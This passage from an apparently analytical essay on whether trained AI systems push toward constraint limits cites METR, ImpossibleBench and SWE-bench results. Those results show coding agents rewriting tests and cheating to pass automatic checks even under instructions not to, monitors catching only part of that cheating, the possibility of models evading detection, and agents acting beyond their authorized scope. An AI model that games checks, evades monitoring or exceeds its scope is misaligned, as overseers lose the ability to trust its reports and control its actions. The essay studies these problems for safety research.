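| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR warns that none of these figures robustly measures the model's capabilities. The gap between them is still informative, because a developer who relied only on the automatic checks would credit the model with a horizon more than 20 times as long. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its long tasks, which implies that it detected cheating in every attempt at them.

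The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect such rates. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The rate of cheating that a study finds also depends on how well its monitors detect it. When Zhong and colleagues asked language models to spot cheating in transcripts from the altered SWE-bench tasks, the models caught only 42 to 65 per cent of it. METR adds that if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, it might have learned to evade detection. Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their authorized scope suggest that such behaviour also occurs outside tests.

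### Two kinds of behaviour

A policy whose cost settles just below its limit has complied with the limit and used nearly all the slack. When a coding agent rewrites a test, its program was wrong from the start and the check failed to catch it, so the agent has not approached a limit. The cost results are therefore evidence about whether optimization leads to the boundary, while the coding results are evidence about whether trained systems find wrong solutions that a check accepts. A verified planner would be in danger if it both moved to the boundary and found such solutions, but neither kind of experiment tests the combination.

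None of these systems was checked by a formal verifier either. A unit test checks a few inputs, while a proof can cover them all, so a verifier with the right specification would reject a program that only recognizes the tests. An agent also can't edit a proof checker it has no access to. But the specification can be wrong. Suppose it is meant to require a program to return n² for every n, but a typo makes it require 5 when n is 2. The verifier will then accept only programs with that mistake, and an agent that reports the error is more useful than one that finds a way to pass.

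The best evidence for strong pressure is that costs stayed near the limit under most training settings and moved with it when Tomilin and colleagues changed it. The agents' high rates of cheating to pass the check, even under strict instructions not to, also support this.

The unused allowances in CRAX are evidence against treating trained systems as exact maximizers, as is the fall in GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent. A sentence in the instructions caused that fall, and it would not have stopped an exact maximizer of the test score. The result fits the view that trained systems need not maximize any single score, but it covers only one model on one set of problems, and the same model's rate was still 54 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks.

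### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures how far verified outputs are from the limit as search grows. Wachi and colleagues increased the number of candidates, but they used a neural network as the filter and counted unsafe responses instead of measuring distance from a limit. Tomilin and colleagues moved the limit but did not vary the search. The extra attempts in ImpossibleBench are a form of search, but there is no obvious way to measure how close a program that passes a test is to failing it.

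An experiment could fill this gap by using a formal verifier, a numerical limit and a slightly wrong world model. A more accurate simulator would stand in for the real world. The researchers would run the same planner with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, then with tree search and an exact solver. For each accepted plan, they would record the slack, the performance and whether the plan was unsafe in the simulator. They would also need a control in which performance gets worse towards the limit, because slack should then grow as the amount of search increases.

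The earlier example of a language model that imitates cautious reactor operators illustrates strong pressure toward the limit. If the planner keeps the highest-yield accepted proposal, its average slack falls from about 25 degrees with one proposal to 10 with ten and 3 with a hundred. If a real planner's slack levelled off at 10 degrees instead, a 3-degree error in the limit would do little harm, even with much more search.

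Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning may already have some of the data, because training logs usually record the constrained quantity for each run. They could publish how far runs fall below the limit as well as how far they exceed it, and compare the distance below the limit between weaker and stronger training methods.
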